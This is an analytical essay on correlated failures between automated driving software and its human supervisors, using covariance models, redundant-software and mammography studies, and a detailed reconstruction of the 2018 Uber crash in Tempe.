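# Hard driving scenarios as a shared cause of failure in automated vehicles and their human supervisors

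## Why the software and its human supervisor may fail together

In a supervised automated vehicle, software steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when the software gets something wrong. Some of these vehicles are ordinary cars. Tesla, for example, sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes and makes turns. It still requires the driver to monitor the road (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). Others are prototypes of driverless cars, which companies test on public streets with a paid operator behind the wheel. "Supervisor" here means either the car owner or the paid operator.

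Both arrangements depend on the supervisor being good at what the software is bad at. Developers can train software to handle ordinary traffic well, and much of what remains is edge cases, rare situations that they did not design or train it to handle. People seem well suited to these. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* gives the example of a driver who sees a ball roll into the street and looks out for a child chasing it, though no driving school taught that case. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, the self-driving-car commentator Brad Templeton (2018) makes a stronger claim, that the errors of the car and the safety driver should be "reasonably independent events" and sometimes negatively correlated, because a complex scene that troubles the car may also make the safety driver more diligent. If the errors are independent, a supervisor who misses one hazard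 in a thousand will miss only one in a thousand of the hazards that defeat the software.

The same scenes may be hard for both the software and its human supervisor. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road offers little contrast to either a camera or a human eye. A supervisor's average miss rate mostly reflects easier hazards, many of which the software would have handled anyway. Safety depends instead on the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the software's failures that the supervisor also misses. If darkness or a blocked view causes many of those failures, that share could be considerably higher than the average.

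Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, conjectured that driving software fails more often in heavy traffic, at complex intersections and in bad weather or light, rather than at random. They recorded where a camera-based driving model departed from what a human driver had done, then trained a second model to use the scene to predict those departures, with some success. Some scenes are therefore harder for software than others, which is some reason to take seriously the objection that software and supervisor may fail together. But the study treated the human driver's manoeuvre as correct, so it could not show whether people find the same scenes hard.

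Using one perception system to check another works best when their errors are statistically independent, as Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They found that neural networks doing the same vision task can make correlated errors even when the networks have different architectures and separate training data. This result does not apply directly to a human supervisor, because a person differs from a neural network far more than two networks differ from each other. But it does show that independence needs evidence, since building two systems separately is not enough to ensure it.

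People and machines may have different weaknesses, which would weaken the objection. Koopman's *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns developers that automation may have difficulty in different situations from those that trouble human drivers, so crash data from human driving can hide the automation's problems. Koopman was concerned with validating software, but such a difference would also help supervision, because the human could handle situations that the software handles badly.

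### How a supervised vehicle works

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Tesla's package is a Level 2 system, or partial automation, which means it steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise at all times. SAE International explains that a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver must detect and respond to them. A Level 2 car therefore needs a supervisor in normal operation, even if nothing malfunctions.

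At Level 3 and above, the software performs the whole driving task within any road, speed or weather limits its maker sets. SAE International calls this software an automated driving system. A finished system needs nobody watching the road, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. Someone must watch the road when a prototype is driving, because its developers do not yet know how it will fail.

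The levels define roles but don't measure how well anyone performs them. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. The driver may be a test operator who follows a company's procedures or a car owner who has had no training in supervision. The injury lawyer Brian White told Osmonbekov that the failing vision or slow reactions that draw some older drivers to the product also make them a "poor backup for the software".

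For the software's side of the work, the best-documented example is the prototype that Uber was testing when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the design in its 2019 report. It had four stages:

- **Sensing.** Eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar scanned the surroundings. Radar times the echo of radio waves, and lidar does the same with laser pulses, so both measure distance directly.
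- **Classification.** The software combined the sensor data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
- **Path prediction.** The label largely determined where the software expected the object to go. It expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary. Each time an object's label changed, the software stopped using the record of its earlier movement.
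- **Braking.** If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software adjusted speed or steering. If avoiding a collision needed very hard braking (more than 7 metres per second squared), it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over.

The system did not alert the operator during that one-second delay. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Uber later changed several of these rules, and other companies' systems differ; some use a single learned model for much of the chain. Still, an error at any stage leaves the supervisor in a car that keeps driving as though the road were clear.

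The supervisor also has to work through a sequence of steps: look at the right place, recognise the hazard, decide to intervene, and brake or steer. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which drivers must perceive a situation, understand it and project how it will develop before they can act. A manual driver who sees a pedestrian step out just brakes, but a supervisor must also judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber made this harder because, according to the NTSB, it expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely when the software had mislabelled something. At 45 mph, the top speed Uber allowed in its Tempe tests, a car travels about 20 metres during each second the supervisor waits.

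Sometimes the software detects a problem and warns the supervisor. A silent failure, in which it gives no warning, is harder to handle because the supervisor has only the scene itself to go on, and the software has just failed to handle that same scene. The simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) staged a silent failure by sending a partially automated car on a path towards a motorcycle, after telling participants that they must intervene if the car behaved unsafely. The US road-safety agency NHTSA is investigating cases in which Teslas using the system ran red lights, and Osmonbekov reports that the agency will examine whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

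### Three routes to a double failure

A double failure occurs when the automation fails and the supervisor does not correct it in time. One possible cause is shared difficulty, where a hazard is hard for both the software and the supervisor to see or make sense of. The supervisor may then recognise the hazard too late, even while watching the road and ready to act.

The software and its supervisor can also fail together because the supervisor is not looking. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reports dozens of dangerous instances of drivers falling asleep in the United States and Canada. Milder lapses are probably far more common. A driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) said of the early days with the car, "I was just not paying attention". This kind of failure can happen even in an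 easy scene, since a sleeping supervisor will miss a fire engine in full sun.

A supervisor can also fail through misplaced trust, seeing the object clearly but expecting the car to deal with it. In the test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes before the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object.

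The objection concerns only shared difficulty, which needs different remedies from other causes of failure. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can alert a supervisor who has looked down at a phone, but it does not help one who is already watching a dark road. Better headlights might help that supervisor, but not one who is asleep. Neither measure does much about misplaced trust, for which Victor and colleagues recommend either automation that does not rely on the driver or a design that leaves no doubt that the driver must act.

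These causes of failure can compound. Templeton accepts that safety drivers grow more complacent as the car improves, and a complacent driver has less time to react to a difficult scene. A supervisor who looks up with two seconds to spare might avoid a brightly lit truck but not a dim shape that takes another second to identify. An unclear object also gives a trusting supervisor a reason to wait and see what the car does. Long, uneventful use is now normal for some drivers. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes owners who hand over nearly all their driving while remaining responsible for it.

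### Four kinds of hard scenario

A scenario is hard for an observer, human or machine, if that observer is more likely than usual to recognise the hazard late or not at all. Darkness, occlusion, unusual road users and ambiguous objects probably make scenarios hard for both humans and machines. The explanations below are hypotheses.

In the dark, camera images have less contrast and more noise. Radar and lidar supply their own signal and should be affected much less, although a system that relies on cameras to identify what the other sensors have found could still have difficulty. People see less detail and contrast at night, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that drivers also scan a narrower area, which could make them slower to notice someone approaching from the side. It is therefore more plausible that darkness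 would impair both the car and its supervisor when the car uses only cameras than when it has lidar.

Occlusion usually affects drivers and sensors alike. A parked van that hides a child from the driver will usually hide the child from the cameras and lidar too, although sensors mounted higher or farther out may see more. People may be better at inferring what is hidden. Wang and colleagues treat a parked vehicle or an advertising board as a cue from which a driver can anticipate a hidden pedestrian, much as a rolling ball suggests a child. But supervisors may not make such inferences while the car drives itself, and software can also learn to slow down near parked vans.

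Unusual road users, such as pedestrians where nobody normally walks or riders of odd vehicles, may be hard for both the software and its supervisor to recognise. Software that learns from examples has trouble with situations unlike its training data. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* illustrates this with a system trained only on sunny days that then has to operate in rain. People may have trouble because they don't expect such road users. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) applies to driving a theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors. If the theory is right, a driver who does not expect a pedestrian on a fast road might take longer to recognise one. The overlap between the software's failures and the supervisor's could easily be partial, though, because a lifetime of seeing people in all sorts of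 postures and places may help a driver more than surprise hinders them.

Some objects are visible but ambiguous, such as something in the lane that could be an empty bag or a lump of concrete. Software may switch between labels or treat the object as a false alarm. In Uber's design, each change of label also disrupted the prediction of where the object would go. The supervisor has to decide whether to brake, knowing that a sudden stop risks a rear-end collision, and usually cannot tell whether the car has detected the object.

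### What would settle the question

Suppose that attentive supervisors miss 1% of all hazards. If they miss 10% of the hazards that the software also misses, the objection is correct and the average badly overstates the protection they provide. If they miss about 1% of those hazards, the software's failures are no harder for people than other hazards are. A figure below 1% would mean that people are especially good at edge cases. The rate might be high for hazards that cameras miss in the dark but about 1% for odd-looking vehicles in daylight.

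The comparison has to hold attention constant. Night driving, for instance, brings both poor visibility and tired drivers, so a high miss rate at night could come from either. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by running their simulated night drives between 9 am and 5 pm. The hazards also have to be ones the software actually missed. Researchers who script a failure choose the hazard themselves, so they can learn whether darkness slows the supervisor but not whether it would have made the software fail.

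Studying only equally attentive supervisors excludes one of the better arguments on the other side. The negative correlation that Templeton expects depends on safety drivers paying more attention in complex scenes. A conditional miss rate at or below the overall rate in such a study would still refute the objection. A rate well above it would confirm that the scenes are hard for both the software and the supervisor, but the study would not measure how much extra attention reduces the problem on the road.

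## How shared difficulty changes the odds of a double failure

A short formula connects the difficulty of a scenario to the conditional miss rate. Let x stand for a scenario with a hazard in it, such as a cyclist crossing an unlit road in the rain. The machine's difficulty function, m(x), is the probability that the software misses the hazard in that scenario, and h(x) is the probability that the human supervisor misses it. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen hazard occurs in scenario x. The overall miss rates, E[m] for the machine and E[h] for the supervisor, are averages weighted by p(x), so common scenarios count more.

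Now fix the scenario and assume that, within it, the two fail independently. On that road, in that rain, knowing that the software missed the cyclist would give no further clue as to whether the supervisor will. The probability that both miss is then m(x)h(x), and averaging over scenarios gives:

P(both fail) = Σ p(x) m(x) h(x) = E[mh]

The covariance of m and h is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or E[mh] − E[m]E[h]. Rearranging gives:

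P(both fail) = E[m]E[h] + Cov(m, h)

Someone who simply multiplied the two overall miss rates would get E[m]E[h], which is right only if the covariance is zero. Dividing by E[m] gives the conditional miss rate:

P(supervisor misses, given that the machine misses) = E[h] + Cov(m, h) / E[m]

Good software has a small E[m], so even a tiny covariance can raise this rate a lot.

The covariance is positive if scenarios that are harder than usual for the machine tend to be harder than usual for the supervisor too. It is negative if the supervisor tends to do better than usual where the machine does worse, as Templeton expects of safety drivers in complex scenes. It is zero if the two difficulties have no overall tendency to rise or fall together, which includes the case where either one is the same in every scenario.

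A supervisor who sleeps through the whole drive has a difficulty function of h(x) = 1 in every scene. Every machine failure becomes a double failure, yet the covariance is zero because h(x) doesn't vary between scenes. Inattention that is equally likely in every scene therefore raises E[h] without creating any covariance. But if attention is worse in the scenes that are hard for the machine, the covariance reflects that pattern of inattention as well as shared difficulty.

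### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 99% of hazards are ordinary and 1% are hard for both the machine and the supervisor. A million hazards would turn out like this:

| | Ordinary hazards | Hard hazards | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Machine's miss rate | 0.1% | 20% | 0.30% |
| Supervisor's miss rate | 1% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Machine misses | 990 | 2,000 | 2,990 |
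| Both miss | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives a double failure rate of about 0.0045% of hazards, or 45 per million. The true rate is about 0.10%, some 23 times higher. Hard hazards are only 1% of the total but make up two thirds of the machine's misses, so the double failure rate depends heavily on how well the supervisor handles them. The supervisor misses about 34% of the hazards that the machine misses, compared with 1.5% of hazards overall.

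The supervisor still catches two thirds of the machine's failures, so supervision is well worth having. But a developer who had planned for 45 double failures would get about 1,000.

Now suppose that the supervisor misses 1% of hard hazards, the same as for ordinary ones. The machine is still 200 times worse on hard hazards, but multiplying the overall miss rates gives the correct number of double failures, 30 in the million. If extra vigilance cut the supervisor's miss rate on hard hazards to 0.2%, there would be 14 double failures, fewer than the 30 predicted by multiplication. Supporting the objection therefore requires evidence about people as well as software.

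Suppose, with the original numbers, that the developers make the machine ten times better on ordinary hazards. Its misses fall from 2,990 to about 2,100, but double failures fall only from 1,010 to 1,001. The conditional miss rate rises to 48%, even though the car is slightly safer, because a larger share of the remaining failures are hard ones. The same tenfold improvement on hard hazards instead would cut double failures to 110. A high conditional miss rate is therefore a poor measure of danger unless one also knows how often the machine fails.

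The example assumes that all hard hazards are equally hard, which is unlikely. Suppose that in half of them the machine misses 40% and the supervisor 90%, while in the other half the machine misses none and the supervisor 10%. The averages for hard hazards are still 20% and 50%, but double failures rise to about 1,800 and the conditional miss rate to about 61%. Assuming independence within a scenario is therefore safe only if the scenarios are narrow. A study that sorted hazards into "day" and "night" would leave much of the shared difficulty within each category undetected.

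### Independently written software

The idea comes from software engineering. If several teams separately write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs, one team's mistake won't necessarily cause a failure. Engineers hoped that these programs would fail independently, so that they could multiply the individual failure rates to get the chance of programs failing together.

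Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was probably mistaken. They imagined drawing programs at random from everything that a population of programmers might write, and considered the proportion of those programs that would fail on a given input. If this proportion is θ(x), two programs drawn independently both fail on a random input with probability:

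E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would suggest, even if the teams never communicate. One program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other will fail too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%.

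The discrepancy can be far larger when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs caused only 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but would have cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

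*Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that supported the theory. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately developed programs on a million test cases and found many more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Redundancy helped, as the supervisor does in the worked example, but by less than multiplying the individual failure probabilities would suggest.

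Eckhardt and Lee's result is too pessimistic for a car and its supervisor, because their programs all come from one population and share one difficulty function. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between these functions replaces the variance of the single one. Because a covariance can be negative, such programs could in theory fail together less often than independent ones.

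Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The one experimental case of it they cite used deliberately seeded errors, and they call it rather contrived. They also point out that a second program with quite different weaknesses may still be so unreliable overall that it makes a worse partner than another program of the first kind. They advise measuring the dependence instead of assuming there is none, and this seems right for safety drivers too.

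### A person and a computer reading mammograms

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied this reasoning to a person working with a machine in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. Their case was breast cancer screening, in which a trained reader examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. A computer aid marks areas that the reader should look at but might otherwise overlook.

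The researchers first modelled only patients who have cancer, and assumed that the signs go unnoticed only if the reader and the computer both miss them. If the two examine the images separately, the covariance formula gives the probability that both miss the signs. But the researchers doubted that readers work separately from the computer. A reader who knows what the computer has marked may search differently, or judge a faint shadow differently. The formula's assumption would then fail, because even for a given image, the computer's output would affect the reader's chance of a miss.

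Their second model therefore gives the reader two miss rates for each kind of case. Call them hS(x) when the machine succeeds and hF(x) when it fails. The reader's overall probability of missing a cancer is:

P(reader fails) = Σ p(x) [hS(x)(1 − m(x)) + hF(x)m(x)]

Strigini and colleagues tested this with made-up but realistic values. On difficult cancers, the computer missed 41%, and the reader missed 90% of cancers when the computer failed but 40% when it succeeded. On easy cancers, the computer missed 7%, and the reader missed 18% when it failed and 14% when it succeeded. If difficult cases were a tenth of all cancers, readers would miss 18.9% overall. Cutting the computer's miss rate tenfold on easy cancers would lower that only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult ones would lower it to 17.1%. They concluded that average failure rates are a poor guide when difficulty varies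 this much, and that developers should concentrate on cases where the computer's output makes the most difference to the reader.

Only part of this formula applies to a supervised car. Both terms matter in screening because a reader can miss a cancer that the computer has correctly marked. But when a car brakes for a hazard by itself, it usually doesn't matter whether the supervisor noticed the hazard. The probability of a double failure is therefore E[m·hF], where hF is the supervisor's miss rate when the machine has failed.

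Strigini and colleagues warn that a gap between hF and hS has two possible explanations. The machine's output may be influencing the person, or the category may mix easier cases, which person and machine both tend to get right, with harder ones, which both tend to get wrong. If the category is mixed, the person might do just as well or badly without the machine. Telling these explanations apart requires showing people the same cases with and without the machine's output.

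### When the machine's silence misleads the person

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) made such a comparison in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the computer had missed. The computer had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong places, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers judged the cases with the computer's marks available. They did so badly that the researchers wondered whether the cancers were too hard to see, so they gave the same images, without the marks, to 19 other readers of similar experience.

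| Cancers, by the computer's output | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 21% | 46% |

The right-hand column reflects difficulty alone, because those readers never saw the computer's output. They missed 10% of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly and 54% of those it had left blank. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) also found a strong correlation between reader and computer errors in a larger trial with the same computer aid. Readers who had the aid saw the same images but missed 79% of the cancers it had left blank. Difficulty does not explain this higher rate. The absence of marks seems to have made these readers less likely to recall the patient.

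Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on an X-ray. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it. The difference was still significant, though it rests on only five cancers. The researchers did not assign readers to the two conditions at random. Readers with the aid also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, which could be chance but might mean they were less inclined to recall anyone. They had previously used the aid on cases where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them it would now do worse.

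The larger trial avoided the problem of comparing different people, because its 50 readers saw every case both with and without the aid. It found a much smaller effect. On cancers that the computer had missed, readers went from right to wrong with the aid 89 times and from wrong to right 73 times, a net loss of 16 in roughly 750 decisions. On cancers that it had marked correctly, 147 decisions changed for the better and 113 for the worse. The 2004 experiment found its largest effect on cancers with no marks at all, and the trial included few of these. That may explain part of the difference, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

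Skilled people may also be susceptible to it. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial and found that the six readers best at telling cancers from normal cases recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult cancers when they had the aid. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose where to divide the readers and cases after seeing the results.

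*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argues that laziness is too simple an explanation for all this. A person may stop searching early because images the computer hasn't marked are usually normal, or may see something suspicious but demand stronger evidence before acting because the computer hasn't marked it. Either response can be reasonable on average and still cause a miss when the computer is wrong.

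Something similar could happen in a car if the supervisor sees a vague shape ahead and the car does not slow down when it should. In the worked example, the machine misses 0.30% of hazards overall. A supervisor who knew only that figure, and who believed that the car rarely braked for nothing, should cut the odds that the shape is a hazard by a factor of more than 300. But in a hard scene the machine misses 20% of hazards, so the right factor is about five. A supervisor who used the overall figure in a hard scene would make the same mistake as the developer who multiplied the averages.

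The formula can allow for this. Let h(x) be the miss rate of an equally attentive person who gets no cue from the machine, and let s(x) be the change in that rate when the machine fails silently, so that hF(x) = h(x) + s(x). Then:

P(double failure) = E[m]E[h] + Cov(m, h) + E[ms]

The covariance still captures shared difficulty, and the last term captures the effect of the machine's silence. If silence raised the supervisor's miss rate on hard hazards in the worked example from 50% to 70%, and made no difference on ordinary ones, double failures would rise from 1,010 to 1,410 and the conditional miss rate from 34% to 47%. The 2004 experiment found a rise close to 20 points for visible but unmarked cancers, but readers studying still images are too unlike drivers for that figure to apply to driving. Drivers have only seconds to decide, and they may also watch less closely after the car has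 performed well for a long time.

This affects which experiments can answer the question. Testing how well alert people spot pedestrians in the dark while driving manually estimates h(x), but leaves out any effect that the car's failure to react has on the supervisor. Staging a silent failure in a simulator measures hF(x) directly, though neither method measures m(x).

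## Whether the pedestrian in the 2018 Uber crash was hard to see

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's prototype hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The software did not brake for her, and the supervisor started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The crash supports the objection, as an example of shared difficulty, only if the software failed because Herzberg was hard to perceive and a supervisor who was watching the road would also have recognised her too late. She may seem to have been hard to see, because it was night, she wore a dark coat, and she seems to appear suddenly in the video that police released.

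### What the software did with the sensor data

The car's sensors detected Herzberg despite the darkness. According to the NTSB, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction | Supervisor |
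|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | None yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | Looking down |
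| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent | Looking down |
| 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, alarm sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Starts to steer |

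For more than four seconds as Herzberg walked across the road, the software never predicted that she would cross into the car's path. Its record of her movement would have shown that she was crossing, but it discarded that record each time it changed its label for her. Whenever a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that she would follow the lane.

Even if the software had labelled her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assumed that pedestrians near a crosswalk intended to cross, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, attributes the failure to a design that did not account for jaywalking. Yet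 Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its supervisors told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding Herzberg then required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software waited one second, as it was designed to. After that, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car had already slowed from 45 mph to about 40, only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

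The car could have slowed much more before the impact. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g at the site, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. It was roughly 73 feet from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit the pedestrian, but at far less than the actual 39 mph.

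Herzberg was in some ways hard to perceive. The transport researcher Noah Goodall noted in IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* (2018) that a person pushing a bicycle hung with bags makes an unfamiliar shape in lidar data. Darkness may also have contributed indirectly. Footage from the software's own forward camera shows Herzberg only from about 2 seconds before impact, so for most of the approach the cameras may have been little help in identifying what the lidar had found.

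### Where the supervisor was looking

The supervisor looked down just before the radar detected Herzberg and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that while the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest glance there lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. The phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Police counted more than 200 glances at the same spot in 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018).

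Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, deny that she was watching the show and argue in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that she was doing what Uber had told her to do. She said she was only listening to the show and was checking Uber's work messages on a different phone. The distinction mattered to the criminal case, in which she later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, but it matters little here because either way she was looking at a screen instead of the road.

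The safety driver started to steer within about a second of looking up. Herzberg was only about 60 feet away by then, so the driver's quick reaction is little evidence of whether anyone could have recognised Herzberg from farther back. The crash itself therefore provides no measurement of h(x), the chance that an attentive person would have missed her. That chance has to be estimated from what investigators learned about the site.

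### How visible Herzberg was

The first public evidence suggested that nobody could have seen Herzberg in time. In the dashboard video she becomes visible about 2 seconds before impact, first her white shoes and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. AZ Bike Law's *uber involved pedestrian fatality* quotes Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, as saying that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", human or automated, because of how Herzberg came from the shadows.

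Goodall pointed out a problem with this within days. Herzberg had to walk about 42 feet across open lanes to reach the point of impact. That takes more than 10 seconds at the walking speed engineers assume when they time crossing signals. Even a fast runner would have needed more than 3 seconds, so she had been in the road for some time before the camera showed her.

The camera also made the road look much darker than it was. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night in the following days found visibility considerably better than in the video. A reporter's footage, described in Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), was also brighter. According to ISHN's *self driving uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, the NTSB's preliminary report placed the crossing in a section without direct lighting. But the final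 report identified working streetlights 47 and 57 feet from the point of impact, and investigators concluded that there was enough light for the supervisor to detect Herzberg's movements.

Four days after the crash, Tempe police had an officer of similar height to Herzberg, in similar dark clothing, stand holding a bicycle at points along her likely path. Another officer drove the Uber car towards the site at 5 mph and could see the stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The test reproduced the lighting, but the driver knew that there was a pedestrian to find and roughly where to look. At that speed, the driver also had about nine times as long to cover the distance as the supervisor would have had. Drivers who aren't warned generally recognise pedestrians in dark clothing only at much shorter distances.

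The NTSB also found that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg after the first radar detection, at about 350 feet. She could still have been hard to pick out against the background.

Wolf Technical Services, a firm that Tempe police hired to study the lighting, made the strongest claim that the pedestrian was visible. According to Phoenix New Times, the firm's opinion was that a driver with the minimum legal eyesight could have recognised a person walking across the road from 1,700 feet, even without headlights. Wolf found two to three times the light needed for a person with normal vision to see colour and fine detail. Even in that light, a dark coat may have little contrast with the background, and at 1,700 feet a standing adult looks only about a third as tall as the full moon. Wolf also concluded that all the streetlights had been on, but police told the NTSB that one of the six near the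 site was out. That light was 158 feet beyond the crash site, so the outage probably made little difference.

Judging by her walking pace, Herzberg stepped off the median when the car was roughly 450 feet away, so a driver could not have seen her in the road that night from either the 637-foot or the 1,700-foot distance. But a driver needed far less than 450 feet to see her and stop.

### How much time an attentive driver had

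When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still in a long, gentle curve and had not yet come out from under a highway overpass. Drivers in a curve don't usually look outside the lanes they are travelling in, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her at that point. The car reached the straight section of road 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit her. She was then entering the lane next to the car's, within the area an attentive driver would normally scan.

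The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection. It does not show the calculation, but it gives a stopping time of 2.1 seconds from 44 mph and appears to have subtracted this from the time left before impact at each point. That method gives exactly 3.5 seconds for the radar detection (5.6 minus 2.1) and 1.8 seconds for the straight (3.9 minus 2.1), close to the published 1.9.

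That subtraction makes the deadline too early. A car braking steadily to a halt covers ground at half its original speed on average, so it needs only half the distance it would have covered in the same time without braking. It is better to subtract distances. At 44 mph a car travels 64.5 feet per second, and braking at 0.92 g stops it in:

v² / 2a = 64.5² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

A driver who reached the straight 243 feet away could therefore travel another 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, before braking. The NTSB did not publish the figures in the right-hand column below, which are calculated from its measurements.

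| Starting point | Distance to point of impact | NTSB's time to begin full braking | Time based on stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects Herzberg | 350 feet | 3.5 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Car reaches the straight | 243 feet | 1.9 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

These times assume that the brakes reach full force at once. Real brakes take a moment to do so, and some drivers brake less hard than they could, so the true deadlines are somewhat earlier. On the other hand, the calculation holds the car at 44 mph until the driver brakes, when it was already slowing a little for the turn.

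Whether a person could have met these deadlines depends on response time. Marc Green is an expert witness on human factors, the study of how people perceive and act in real conditions, and a critic of the official findings on this crash. His *Death By Uber 3* cites a simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson (2009) in which a vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the participant's lane. People driving manually responded in about 0.9 seconds on average, and people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

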